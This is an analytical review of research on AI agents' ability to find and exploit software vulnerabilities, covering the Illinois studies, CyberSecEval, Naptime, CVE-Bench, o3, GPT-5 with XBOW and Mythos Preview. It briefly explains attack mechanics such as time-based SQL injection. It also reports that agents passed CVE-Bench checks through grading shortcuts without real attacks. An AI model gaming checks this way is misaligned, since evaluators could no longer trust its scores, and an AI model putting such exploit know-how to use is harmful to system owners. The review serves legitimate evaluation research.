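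The group's next study, in April 2024, used 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities in real software, meaning flaws that are publicly disclosed but still unpatched on the target. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when it had the CVE description, a flaw's short entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Without the description it exploited one (7%). GPT-3.5, the open models and two open-source scanners, ZAP and Metasploit, exploited none. The group concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it.

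*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tries to overcome this weakness by dividing the work among several agents. A planning agent explores the website and decides which pages to attack. A manager then chooses among six specialists, such as one for database attacks, and can send a specialist back with better instructions. No agent receives a description of the flaw. In the June 2024 version of the paper, the team exploited 53% of 15 flaws at least once in five attempts, 2.7 times the rate of a single GPT-4 agent that also had no description. A single agent with the description had a success rate about 1.4 times the team's.

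The group later revised the paper to cover 14 flaws and lowered the team's results from 53% to 42% over five attempts and from 33% to 18% for a single attempt. Removing one flaw cannot account for the whole change. The original 53% is 8 of 15, so dropping a success would leave 7 of 14, or 50%, while 42% is about 6 of 14. *AutoPentest* (2025), a study of another hacking agent, repeats the older 53% figure.

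*AutoPentest* also questions the paper's use of "zero-day". Fang and colleagues applied the term to flaws unknown to whoever runs the target, even if they were already public. All the flaws they tested had CVE entries dating from February to May 2024, after the model's training data ended in December 2023, and they checked that the agents did not search for the flaws online. The study therefore tested whether agents could find known flaws without a hint, not whether they could find flaws that no human had found.

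In the example the researchers describe in most detail, the agents also started with a working login to a website's administration pages. The agent specialising in malicious scripts stopped too early in its first run, found an unlisted flaw in its second, and exploited the intended one in its third. That shows some exploration, but an attacker without a password would first have had to gain access to those pages.

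### Rohlf's objections

The security researcher Chris Rohlf responded to the first paper within weeks in *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (2024). He objected that the group had not described its test sites or compared GPT-4 with existing tools such as sqlmap and Burp, which find the same kinds of flaw by trying many inputs. Without that comparison, a 73% success rate shows that GPT-4 can exploit these flaws, but not that it lets attackers do more than they already could. Fang and colleagues had estimated the cost at $9.81 per website, compared with up to $80 for a human. Rohlf replied that an attacker could also use a conventional tool, which he thought would do as well for much less.

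Rohlf also pointed to a test on about 50 live websites, which the group had chosen because they looked old and poorly maintained. GPT-4 found one flaw, which he called unexploitable. But in the passage he quotes, the group claimed only that the site held no personal information and that the flaw therefore caused no concrete harm. Finding one flaw across 50 sites can't be treated as a 2% success rate, because nobody knows how many of the sites had flaws.

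The April study partly met the demand for a baseline by including the scanners ZAP and Metasploit. But GPT-4 had a description of each flaw, while the scanners had to search for the flaws. The closer comparison is with GPT-4 working without the descriptions, when it exploited one flaw and the scanners exploited none.

Rohlf's second critique was that the agent could search the web and so might have copied public exploits. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, each linked from the flaw's page in the US government's vulnerability database. Most were only a few lines long. Rohlf gave GPT-4 one description without web access, and it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits supplied. This informal test covered only one flaw and didn't use the group's agent, so it shows that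 looking up exploits could matter but not how often it did.

The success rate fell from 87% to 7% without the descriptions, which could be because the agent no longer knew where the flaws were or because it could no longer search for published exploits to copy. Copying cannot explain every success, since GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws and Rohlf found exploits for only 11. Records of the agent's searches would show how many of the other successes were copied.

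This difficulty affects any test with internet access. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) add in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that results from different years are not comparable, because the information available online keeps growing.

The sample was small. If its 15 flaws had been chosen at random, the 95% Wilson interval for 13 successes would be 62–96%. But the researchers chose flaws they could reproduce, and Rohlf suspected that flaws that are easy to reproduce are also easy to exploit. Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology told Gregory (2024) that the label "one-day" can cover both flaws very similar to earlier ones and flaws that are quite new.

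### Results that outsiders could not rerun

The Illinois group said it withheld its prompts for ethical reasons, since criminals could use the same agent. OpenAI had also asked the group not to publish the prompts from the April study. The group offered its prompts to researchers on request. Rohlf replied that the attacks were not new, that criminals probably had similar tools already, and that secrecy mainly hindered defenders.

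The results depended heavily on the withheld material. In the first study, GPT-4's success rate fell from 73.3% to as low as 13% when Fang and colleagues removed parts of the set-up such as the documents and the detailed prompt. In the study of agent teams, removing the documents cut the success rate of single attempts to a quarter. An outsider who rebuilt either agent from the published description and got a poor score could not have known whether the original claim was wrong or the new prompt was worse.

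This criticism was justified, but it doesn't show that the results were false. Other researchers have treated the lack of code as a limit on what they can compare. *AutoPentest* lists the team of agents as not open source. An updated version of *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), a study of agents that try to gain full control of Linux machines, compares systems partly by whether their prompts and code are public. It notes that the Illinois documents are undisclosed.

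The group's later work addresses some of the objections. The researchers monitored the agent teams for web searches, used only flaws from after the model's training cutoff, and again compared the agents with scanners. Kang and colleagues then released CVE-Bench. Agents can try to exploit its flaws with or without a description, so it tests the same thing as the 2024 studies on a larger, public set of targets.

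### Scores that counted failed attacks

Publishing a benchmark lets outsiders rerun it, but the score may still be wrong. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined this problem for tests of AI agents in general. Kang was one of the researchers, and four others came from AISI. They produced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers three matters:

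- **Task validity:** an agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the skill that the task is supposed to test.
- **Outcome validity:** the grading program should report a success only if the agent really solved the task.
- **Reporting:** the developers should disclose known weaknesses, estimate their effect and give suitable baselines.

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. One, a test of customer service agents, included impossible requests for which the right response was to change nothing, so an agent that did nothing could pass 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks.

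They also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench and found two faults that let agents pass without a real attack. The more serious one concerned time-based SQL injection, in which an attacker learns a database's contents from how long it takes to answer. The attacker might tell the database to wait five seconds if a password begins with A. A delayed reply confirms the guess, and the attacker moves on to the next letter. CVE-Bench checked for such attacks by looking for the command SLEEP in the database's log. But the command can appear in the log even if the database never runs it, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query. Zhu and colleagues found that this inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

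The other fault affected attacks that trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The grading program checked only whether something had contacted that server. The agent was on the same internal network, so it could contact the server directly, without attacking the application. In trial runs, agents passed this test so consistently that the researchers suspected a bug. After they fixed it, success rates fell by 10%.

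Zhu and colleagues put the total correction at 33 percentage points, less than the sum of the two effects, which presumably overlap. Older CVE-Bench scores can't all be corrected by subtracting 33 points, because an agent's score rose only if it used one of the shortcuts. Version 2.0 includes the fixes. OpenAI used version 1.0 when it reported a score of 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on 34 tasks, so that score may include attacks that the newer grading program would reject.

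Similar problems arise when agents have to set up the target themselves. *ReproBench* (2026) gives an agent only the CVE number of a flaw in the built-in software of an internet-connected device. The agent has to find the software, get it running and trigger the flaw. In 45.3% of runs, agents simulated the vulnerability instead. A successful attack on a simulation is no evidence that the agent can exploit the real device.

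*From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), an independent study, ranks exploits by AI agents on a four-level scale. An exploit that "runs and prints a marker" ranks below one that reproduces the actual vulnerability. The study takes its cases from published systems and benchmarks and compares their claimed success rates with independent evidence.

### Correct results that do not generalise

Later summaries have sometimes overstated the Illinois results. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) repeats the 87% figure but describes the scanners as commercial, although the group had tested open-source ones. It also calls the flaws in the study of agent teams unpublished and previously unknown, although all of them were in the public catalogue.

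Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best test of whether the findings hold elsewhere. In *CyberEvolver*, they ran four newer models on CVE-Bench version 2.1, both with a simple single agent and with T-Agent, which follows the Illinois team design. The table shows the share of the 40 tasks that each solved at least once in four attempts.

| Model | Single agent, no description | Team, no description | Single agent, with description | Team, with description |
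|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 14.7% | 17.5% | 24.8% | 20.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.8% | 35.0% | 34.5% | 37.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 16.9% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.0% | 22.5% | 24.2% | 22.5% |

Without a description, the team of agents did better than the single-agent systems with all four models, which supports the main finding of the Illinois study. The gains were smaller than that study's factor of 2.7, and for two models they amounted to about one extra task. With a description, the team did better with two models and worse with the other two. This makes sense if the team's main advantage is deciding where to look. But Fan and colleagues limited the single-agent systems to 30 steps and ran the teams at their default settings, so part of the gain may come from extra computing power.

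These results also count against the objection that the 2024 findings depended on one model. Every open model scored zero in the Illinois studies, but all four of these newer open models can exploit some real flaws. None comes close, however, to the 87% that GPT-4 achieved in 2024 when given descriptions of the flaws. Even with 16 attempts, the single agent solved at most 37.5% of the tasks. The models are much newer than that GPT-4, so they are unlikely to be worse at hacking. Probably the original 15 flaws were easier, as Rohlf suspected, or the GPT-4 agent got more help from the web. The stricter grading may also explain part of the difference.

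Descriptions of the flaws still help, but much less than in the original study, where GPT-4 exploited 13 flaws with them and one without. Over 16 attempts, a single agent using Kimi-K2.5 solved 37.5% of the CVE-Bench tasks with descriptions and 20% without.

Low scores may not generalise either, because a better scaffold can raise them. Fan and colleagues built a system that analyses each failed attempt, rewrites parts of the agent's instructions and tools, and keeps the most promising versions. With up to 16 attempts per task, it solved 25–37.5% of the tasks without descriptions, compared with 15–20% for the unchanged agent. *ExploitBench* (2026) measures such effects separately by running a model in a plain standard set-up, again with coaching during the task, and again in its developer's own software.

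Other academics have addressed the small samples. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) uses 100 Linux kernel flaws from 2023 to 2025, so readers can compare flaws that became public before a model's training cutoff with those that became public after it. It also repeats the whole set to see how stable the results are. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) scores each stage separately, from setting up the software to triggering the flaw, which shows where agents fail.

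The leading closed models can now do much harder versions of the 2024 tasks. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits for 8 of the flaws on its own. Running code in a browser is far more difficult than most of the attacks in the Illinois studies. Anthropic compares this with a 2020 finding by the security company Mandiant that 16 of 25 exploits for patched flaws had taken a month or more to appear. This is a developer's own result, but GPT-6 Astra's zero-day exploits in Irregular's tests support the same conclusion.

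In 2024 Rohlf wrote that there was little evidence that language models could discover or exploit complex or novel flaws. That was a reasonable view of GPT-4, but it is no longer true of the best models. The Illinois group was right about the direction of progress, even though its evidence was weaker than its papers' titles suggested. Kapoor and colleagues defend small demonstrations because they can give early warning of abilities that may soon be common, although such studies cannot rank models or show how reliable they are.

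An agent that succeeds with a prepared target may still fail when it has to build the target itself. In *ReproBench*, which requires agents to do this, models reproduced the real flaw in only 5.3% of the combinations of model and vulnerability. The study covers 30 flaws in device software, which can be especially hard to run outside the device. An attacker with access to a live device could skip building a target, but one who wants to develop an exploit unnoticed usually needs a private copy to practise on.

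## Meta's CyberSecEval conclusions and academic results of the same period

In the same months of 2024 as the Illinois papers, Meta published much less alarming findings from CyberSecEval, its series of public security tests for language models. In April its researchers wrote that language models in their current state were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in software exploitation. In July they found that Meta's largest model, Llama 3 405B, gave people no significant advantage in hacking exercises.

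### What the four versions tested

*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), the first version, tests how often models suggest insecure code to programmers and how often they agree to help with cyberattacks. It does not measure hacking skill. On average, the seven models tested suggested vulnerable code in 30% of cases and complied with 53% of requests for help with cyberattacks. A model can comply and still give useless advice, so the 53% figure measures willingness more than capability.

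Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) added tests of exploitation in *CYBERSECEVAL 2*. They gave the model programs of about 100 lines, each with a flaw, and asked for an input that would exploit it. They generated the programs randomly, so no model could have memorised the answers. They also tested whether hidden or hostile instructions could make a model break its rules, and whether the model would run malicious code for a user.

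CyberSecEval 3, released in July 2024, added more realistic attack tests, with simulated phishing conversations, autonomous attacks on a server and a trial with human participants. CyberSecEval 4, released in 2025, focused on defensive tasks such as repairing flaws and analysing malware.

### The autonomous attacks

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) gave each model a Linux machine with common hacking tools and told it to attack a Windows server. In each of 100 rounds, the model wrote a command, and the test software ran it and returned the output. The server was close to a default installation, but one account had the password "Password123!". The prompt included five leaked logins, one of which worked. The researchers checked the records for steps typical of ransomware gangs, from scanning the network to encrypting files.

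The models were good at finding open ports and services, but all their attempts to run exploits failed, and they could not maintain access to the server. Wan and colleagues concluded that the risk of anyone successfully using Llama 3 for autonomous attacks was low.

Only 23 of the study's 85 runs used Llama 3 405B, and the rest used three other models. A model with a 10% chance of success per run would still fail all 23 about 9% of the time. The agent was also basic, as the researchers tried three similar prompts but none of the known techniques for making a model plan its work. They acknowledged that attackers who put more effort into the agent might do better. Attackers would soon be able to try this, since Meta was about to publish the model's files.

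### The trial with 62 employees

The human trial tested uplift directly. Of the 62 Meta employees who took part, 31 had experience of offensive security and 31 were technical staff without it. Each spent an hour attacking one machine using a search engine, then an hour attacking another using a search engine and an unmoderated Llama 3 405B. The model was in a chat window, so participants had to copy text between it and their terminal.

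Both machines were among the easier ones on Hack The Box, a training service for hackers, and the researchers randomised which one each person attacked first. They divided the attack into four phases: scanning the machine, finding a weakness, exploiting it and gaining full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer checked their reports against the terminal records and corrected them.

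The novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, an increase of 22%. When a novice reached the same phase both with and without the model, it took about nine minutes less with the model. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant (p = 0.34 for novices and 0.75 for experts), and no novice gained full control of either machine.

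All participants used the model in the second hour, so practice from the first may have inflated its apparent benefit. Fatigue or a meeting after the session may have reduced it. Randomising the machines did not solve this problem. Solving it would have required half the participants to use the model first.

The novices liked the model more than their results justified. Twenty-two of the 31 said it helped them learn faster or more efficiently, but participants' opinions of the model barely correlated with how much time they saved.

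### What a trial of this size could detect

Wan and colleagues warned that their trial could detect only large effects. The reason is its limited statistical power, which is the probability that a study finds a significant result when an effect of a given size really exists. For a comparison of completion rates like this one, a common approximation is

power ≈ Φ(½ × √D × ln r − 1.96),

where D is the number of phases completed in both hours together, r is the rate at which novices complete phases with the model divided by their rate without it, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The novices completed 71 phases in all. If the model had really made them 50% faster (r = 1.5), the trial would have had only about a 40% chance of detecting it. The chance would have been about 83% for a doubling of the rate and over 99% for a tripling.

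The p-value of 0.34 implies a 95% interval for r of roughly 0.8 to 2, so the result is compatible both with a model that slowed novices down slightly and with one that doubled their speed. These figures are approximate because they treat phases completed by the same person as independent. Meta would have needed more than 80 novices to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% improvement.

Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" in the main text of the study. The data better support their more cautious statement in the appendix that they cannot tell whether the novices' apparent gain came from the model, chance or bias.

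The null result was still useful for Meta's decision to release the model. A company cannot take back a model's files once it has published them, so it most needs to know whether the model turns novices into competent attackers. The trial showed that a dramatic effect of that kind was unlikely, at least when novices worked with a chatbot for an hour. Meta also chose a sensible baseline, access to a search engine, which any attacker has, and tested the model without safeguards.

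### How much of the conflict remains

The academic studies from the same months differed from Meta's in almost every respect. The table includes the Illinois group's first study, the same group's study of agent teams, and the Cybench study by Zhang and colleagues.

| Study | Model | Tools and help | Attempts | Task | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhatt and colleagues, April 2024 | Several, including GPT-4 Turbo | None | Several answers, averaged | Exploit small generated programs | Can the model write an exploit in one answer? |
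| Wan and colleagues, autonomous attacks, July 2024 | Llama 3 405B and three others | Command line, leaked logins | 20–23 runs per model | Attack a Windows server | Can the model carry out the stages of an attack alone? |
| Wan and colleagues, human trial, July 2024 | Llama 3 405B | Chat window, search engine | One hour with the model, one without | Take over an easy training machine | Do people do better with the model than with a search engine alone? |
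| Fang and colleagues, February 2024 | GPT-4 and nine others | Browser, command line, detailed prompt, six documents | Five | Exploit 15 flaws in test websites | Can an agent exploit a flaw alone? |
| Fang and colleagues, June 2024 | GPT-4 | Team of specialised agents | Five | Exploit 15 known flaws without a description | Can a team find and exploit a flaw alone? |
| Zhang and colleagues, August 2024 | Eight models | Command line, standard agent | One, with up to 15 steps | Solve 40 CTFs | How hard a task can an agent solve? |

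The choice of model explains some of the difference. Open models failed to exploit any vulnerabilities in the Illinois studies, so a poor result for Llama 3, another open model, is not surprising. But Meta's autonomous test also included GPT-4 Turbo, which is closely related to the GPT-4 used in the Illinois studies, and in 22 runs it completed none of the steps that Meta classed as high-risk.

Differences in tools and tasks probably matter more. GPT-4's success on websites depended heavily on the documents and the detailed prompt, and Meta's agent had no comparable help. Most of the Illinois tasks also ended once the agent exploited one flaw, while Meta checked for a series of steps before and after a break-in.

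The human trial does not conflict with the Illinois results at all, because those studies did not measure uplift.

Academics and developers did not form two opposing camps. In the Cybench study, even the best model failed most tasks, a result closer to Meta's conclusions than to the Illinois group's. Rohlf, who criticised the Illinois papers, also gave Wan and colleagues feedback on their study, and they cited his objections. His scepticism and Meta's are therefore not fully independent.

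One real disagreement remains over whether models could exploit flaws in real software. Wan and colleagues wrote that finding and exploiting such flaws typically requires reasoning over many steps, with feedback from analysis tools, and that this was beyond the models of the time. The Illinois agents had used feedback from tools to exploit real flaws, though these were already known and mostly in web applications. The studies had so little in common that comparing them could not easily settle whether Meta had underestimated the models or the Illinois group had chosen easy targets.

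### Project Naptime

A month before CyberSecEval 3 appeared, Glazunov and Brand (2024) of Google's Project Zero published something close to a controlled comparison. They took two sets of exploitation tasks from CyberSecEval 2 and ran them with an agent system called Naptime. Meta had shown the model a program and required an answer without any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand thought this made the tasks unrealistically difficult, because human researchers form a guess, test it and try again.

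One of Meta's sample tasks requires the model to count out exactly 92 characters, which language models do badly but a one-line script does perfectly. The program in the task stores text next to a number in memory, and an input that is too long overwrites the number. To get full marks, the model has to supply the 92 characters as filler, followed by characters that the computer will read as a number between 8,316 and 8,337.

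Naptime lets a model run such scripts in Python. Its debugger lets the model pause the program and see how an input has changed the program's memory, so that it can correct an input that almost worked. A code browser finds functions and shows where the program uses them, although 100 lines of code hardly require one. When the model submits an answer, the system checks it automatically. Each attempt can last up to 16 steps. Separate attempts let the model explore different ideas, which it did poorly within a single attempt.

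The scores below are for GPT-4 Turbo, on a scale from 0 to 1. The set-ups marked "with crash detection" use AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory.

| Task and set-up | One attempt | Best of 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Buffer overflow, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Memory corruption, Meta's prompt | 0.12 | Not reported |
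| Memory corruption, Meta's prompt with crash detection | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Memory corruption, Naptime with crash detection | 0.32 | 0.55 |

Google advertised an improvement of up to 20 times, from Meta's published buffer overflow score of 0.05 to a perfect 1.00. The lower score came from one attempt without tools, and the higher one from at least ten attempts with them. With one attempt each, the improvement on Meta's published score is about 14 times. With 20 attempts each, the improvement is five times, because some guesses made without tools earned partial credit.

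On memory corruption, the tools made much less difference. Detecting crashes more reliably raised the single-attempt score from 0.12 to 0.26, and Naptime added only another 0.06. The tools helped more when the model could make many attempts. Google's headline score for these tasks was 0.76, but many of the programs contained an accidental shortcut that let a model crash them with a single unexpected character. The scores in the table come from a rerun without the shortcut.

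Glazunov and Brand did not remove the tools one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed. They also let the model reason before answering, which may account for part of the gain. Weak models could not use the tools well. On buffer overflows, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.21 in 20 attempts with Naptime and 0.19 without it. The instructions also sometimes limited scores. Telling Gemini 1.5 Flash explicitly to find and exploit a vulnerability raised its score in 20 attempts from 0.26 to 0.72.

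Naptime showed that Meta's low scores were a poor measure of what GPT-4 Turbo could do, but it did not refute Meta's view of the practical consequences. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that models needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' daily work, since much of it consists of deciding where to look in a large system. The two companies thus reached similar conclusions about the near future despite very different scores.

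Meta deserves some credit for the correction, since Google could not have rerun the tests if Meta had not published them. Wan and colleagues acknowledged the Naptime results a month later, but ran their own exploitation tests without tools and left improvements like Naptime's to future work.

### Meta's later findings

Progress on real software came quickly. Willison (2024) reported in November that Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, had found a previously unknown flaw in the database SQLite, and that it was fixed before the affected code was released.

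Meta has also changed how it tests. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, uses CyberSecEval only to measure insecure code. To measure hacking skill, Meta used outside benchmarks and an agent with a command line and Python. To check whether a weak agent might be limiting Muse Spark's score, Meta ran Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym in the same set-up. Opus 4.6 scored 72.2%, above the 66.6% that Anthropic had reported at the time, so the set-up probably does not explain Muse Spark's 43.5%. Meta judged the model's cyber risk "moderate or lower" based on its capabilities alone.

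Three months later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the next model. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached Meta's "high" cyber threshold before safeguards, and relied on the safeguards to reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower". The model improved to 59.0% on CyberGym and completed one of Irregular's ten long attacks once in 20 attempts.

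Muse Spark 1.1 was still weak at exploit development. It solved 5 of 869 ExploitGym tasks in two hours, while GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated High, solved 129 in a test by the benchmark's developers. The set-ups differed, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Meta's "high" level is not equivalent to OpenAI's "High", and Meta was unsure whether its model had reached Meta's level.

Meta's own data also support the lesson of Naptime that a model's score depends on how it is tested. With about 10,000 output tokens per attempt, the smallest budget in Meta's chart, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 35.4% of Cybench tasks and its predecessor solved 42.5%. With the full budget, Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% and its predecessor 65.4%. On CyberGym, Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in 73% of the runs in which it used a debugger and 57% of those in which it did not, although it may have chosen the debugger for tasks where debugging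 was more useful.

Meta's conclusions of 2024 and July 2026 concern very different models, but Meta also applied a different burden of proof each time. In 2024 it treated the lack of a significant effect as reassuring, whereas in 2026 it asked whether its evidence could rule out a dangerous capability. A trial of 31 novices could have ruled out only the largest effects.

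## Vulnerabilities found in real software compared with safety verdicts

A developer's tests may miss abilities that a model has, as Meta's exploitation tests did with GPT-4 Turbo. Public demonstrations on real software can reveal these abilities, because one confirmed vulnerability is enough to show that such a find is possible. But they usually don't show how many searches failed or how much of the work a human did. The table pairs five demonstrations with the safety verdict on the same model or the closest one.

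| Verdict | Demonstration | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| o3 below High, April 2025 | Unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, May 2025 | An expert chose the code and sorted the results |
| GPT-5 below High, August 2025 | Attacks on live targets, August 2025 | A specialised scaffold |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash unable to give attackers "breakthrough capabilities", 2025 | Big Sleep's flaw in SQLite, November 2024 | A different model and a specialised agent |
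| Claude Opus 4.6 on general release, February 2026 | Flaws in Firefox 147, early 2026 | The model found flaws but rarely exploited them |
| Claude Mythos Preview for selected partners only, April 2026 | Zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, April 2026 | None, since Anthropic based its decision on these finds |

### o3 and the Linux kernel

In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI concluded that neither model reached its High threshold in cybersecurity. About a month later, the vulnerability researcher Sean Heelan reported that o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. NIST's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) is the flaw's entry in the US vulnerability database.

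The flaw is a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Two connections can share one login session. If one logs off, the kernel releases the memory that holds the user's details, even if the other connection is still using it. An attacker who gets the timing right may be able to corrupt the kernel's memory.

In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) first tested o3 on a similar flaw that he had already found by hand. He gave the model the 3,300 lines of code needed to understand the flaw, an explanation of what the software did and an instruction to look for use-after-free errors, but no tools or scaffold. Over 100 runs, o3 found the flaw 8 times, reported no flaw 66 times and made 28 false reports. (These figures add up to 102, so one may be slightly wrong.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never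 found it.

Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code and ran it another 100 times. It found the original flaw only once, but he noticed the new one among its other reports.

Whether a model finds a flaw depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that finds a flaw in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 100 runs (1 − 0.99^100), but only an 11% chance in 12 runs, the number used for OpenAI's pass@12 scores.

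The discovery does not contradict OpenAI's verdict, because High requires automation and a person did much of this work. Heelan chose the code and the type of error, and had to pick out the real flaw from reports with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50. He also did not describe a working exploit. The new flaw involved the same piece of memory as the one he had found by hand, so the search was much narrower than one of the whole kernel.

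Heelan's result was a good reason to change the tests. Three months later, OpenAI's in-house cyber tests for GPT-5 were still capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks, which don't measure whether a model can find unknown flaws in real code. OpenAI later tested for this with VulnLMP.

Heelan also gives a small piece of evidence about uplift for experts. When he read o3's report, he realised that his own proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. Some of o3's earlier reports contained the same point, but he added that he might have missed it among so many false reports.

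### GPT-5 and XBOW's agent

The GPT-5 system card, published on 7 August 2025, reported modest cyber capability. OpenAI found that the main version was no better than o3 at capture-the-flag challenges and solved none of five cyber range scenarios without hints. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) gave the model 50 turns per challenge, and GPT-5 solved 25 of the 32 easy and medium challenges and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that GPT-5 did not enable "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities", a phrase close to OpenAI's wording for its High capability threshold.

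Eight days later, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) described very different results in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. Their company, XBOW, sells automated penetration testing. In its system, a coordinator directs agents that specialise in different kinds of flaw, and separate programs check each exploit. Before GPT-5, XBOW's best set-up combined Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. Switching to GPT-5 raised the pass rate on XBOW's internal benchmark from 55% to 79% and cut the median number of steps to an exploit from 24 to 17.

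XBOW also repeated a demonstration on live systems listed on HackerOne, where companies invite hackers to test their software. With GPT-5, its agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

De Moor and Ziegler credit their platform with bringing out GPT-5's hidden ability. Their experiment changed the model and kept the platform the same, so it doesn't measure the platform's contribution. For that, XBOW would have had to run GPT-5 on the same targets with a simple scaffold. The experiment does show that GPT-5 was much better than the earlier models within that platform. XBOW had also got little benefit from o3, which suggests that OpenAI's tests missed a real difference between o3 and GPT-5.

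De Moor and Ziegler say they do not dispute OpenAI's assessment, and OpenAI had warned in the card that a better scaffold could raise the scores substantially. Even so, XBOW's results are hard to reconcile with Pattern Labs' conclusion. Flaws that let an agent break into companies' live systems are operationally relevant in the ordinary sense of the words. But if such flaws were enough for a High rating, the older models in XBOW's agent should have been rated High too, since they had also broken into live targets. OpenAI probably meant more serious flaws or better-protected systems, but this is unclear from the threshold's wording.

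OpenAI's policy commits it to rating models with the best available scaffolds, so XBOW's result should at least have led to another test of GPT-5. OpenAI became more cautious about later models. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the company was particularly concerned about models' growing ability to work alone for long periods. Poor test results had been enough for OpenAI to rate GPT-5 below High. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High and applied the safeguards because, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold, it could not rule this out.

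### Big Sleep and Claude Opus 4.6

Google's demonstration and verdict are harder to compare because they concern different systems. Big Sleep found its SQLite flaw after Google's researchers gave it recent code changes and asked it to look for related errors. The closest published verdict is Google DeepMind's assessment of an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash. The two results are compatible, because a specialised agent can find one flaw from a good starting point without giving attackers "breakthrough capabilities". But nobody could have predicted the SQLite discovery from the Gemini model's 6% success rate at exploiting vulnerabilities.

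Claude Opus 4.6, a generally available model, found the Firefox flaws that Anthropic later used to test Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws. It could find such flaws two months before Mythos Preview appeared, though it could rarely exploit them.

### The rise in reported flaws after Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's initiative to secure critical software, offered its partners up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview. Epoch AI then counted the flaws rated High or Critical in severity that 21 notable organisations had published. These ratings describe individual flaws and are unrelated to OpenAI's thresholds. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Organisations take time to publish flaws, so Epoch AI expected the numbers to keep growing.

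An increase of 262% means 3.6 times as many flaws, but it does not mean that Mythos Preview was 3.6 times as good at finding them. The number of flaws found depends on both the effort and the yield:

flaws found = spending on the search × flaws found per dollar.

The yield per dollar rose by about 21% if spending tripled, or fell by about 10% if it quadrupled. Even a constant yield could indicate a better model, because the easiest flaws are usually found first. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to choose between these explanations, and the partners did not pay for their credits.

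The partners' accounts are favourable but don't settle the question either. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Amazon Web Services said the model was better than earlier ones. Palo Alto Networks reported completing a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks, but credited advanced models in general, including OpenAI's. The partners were also not neutral, because they had received free access.

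A better comparison would follow similar organisations that did not have Mythos Preview. The open-source project curl, whose software transfers data over networks, comes close. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that security reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. He wrote that the surge in good reports began in about March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Researchers using other AI tools therefore probably caused much of curl's increase, and may also have contributed to the one at the 21 organisations. But curl is only one project, and its figures count reports of all kinds, whereas Epoch AI counted only serious flaws.

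### What Mythos Preview found in curl

Stenberg never received the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered through the Linux Foundation. Someone else scanned curl with the model and sent him a report in May. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he writes that the report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. His team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Of the other four, three were false positives that described behaviour already mentioned in curl's documentation, and one was an ordinary bug. Epoch AI's summary counts all four as false positives.

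Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos found more flaws, or more advanced ones, than earlier tools had. Three AI tools (AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI's Codex Security) had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in the previous eight to ten months, and had probably found a dozen or more vulnerabilities. He acknowledged that the comparison was not quite fair, because the earlier tools had more and easier bugs to find.

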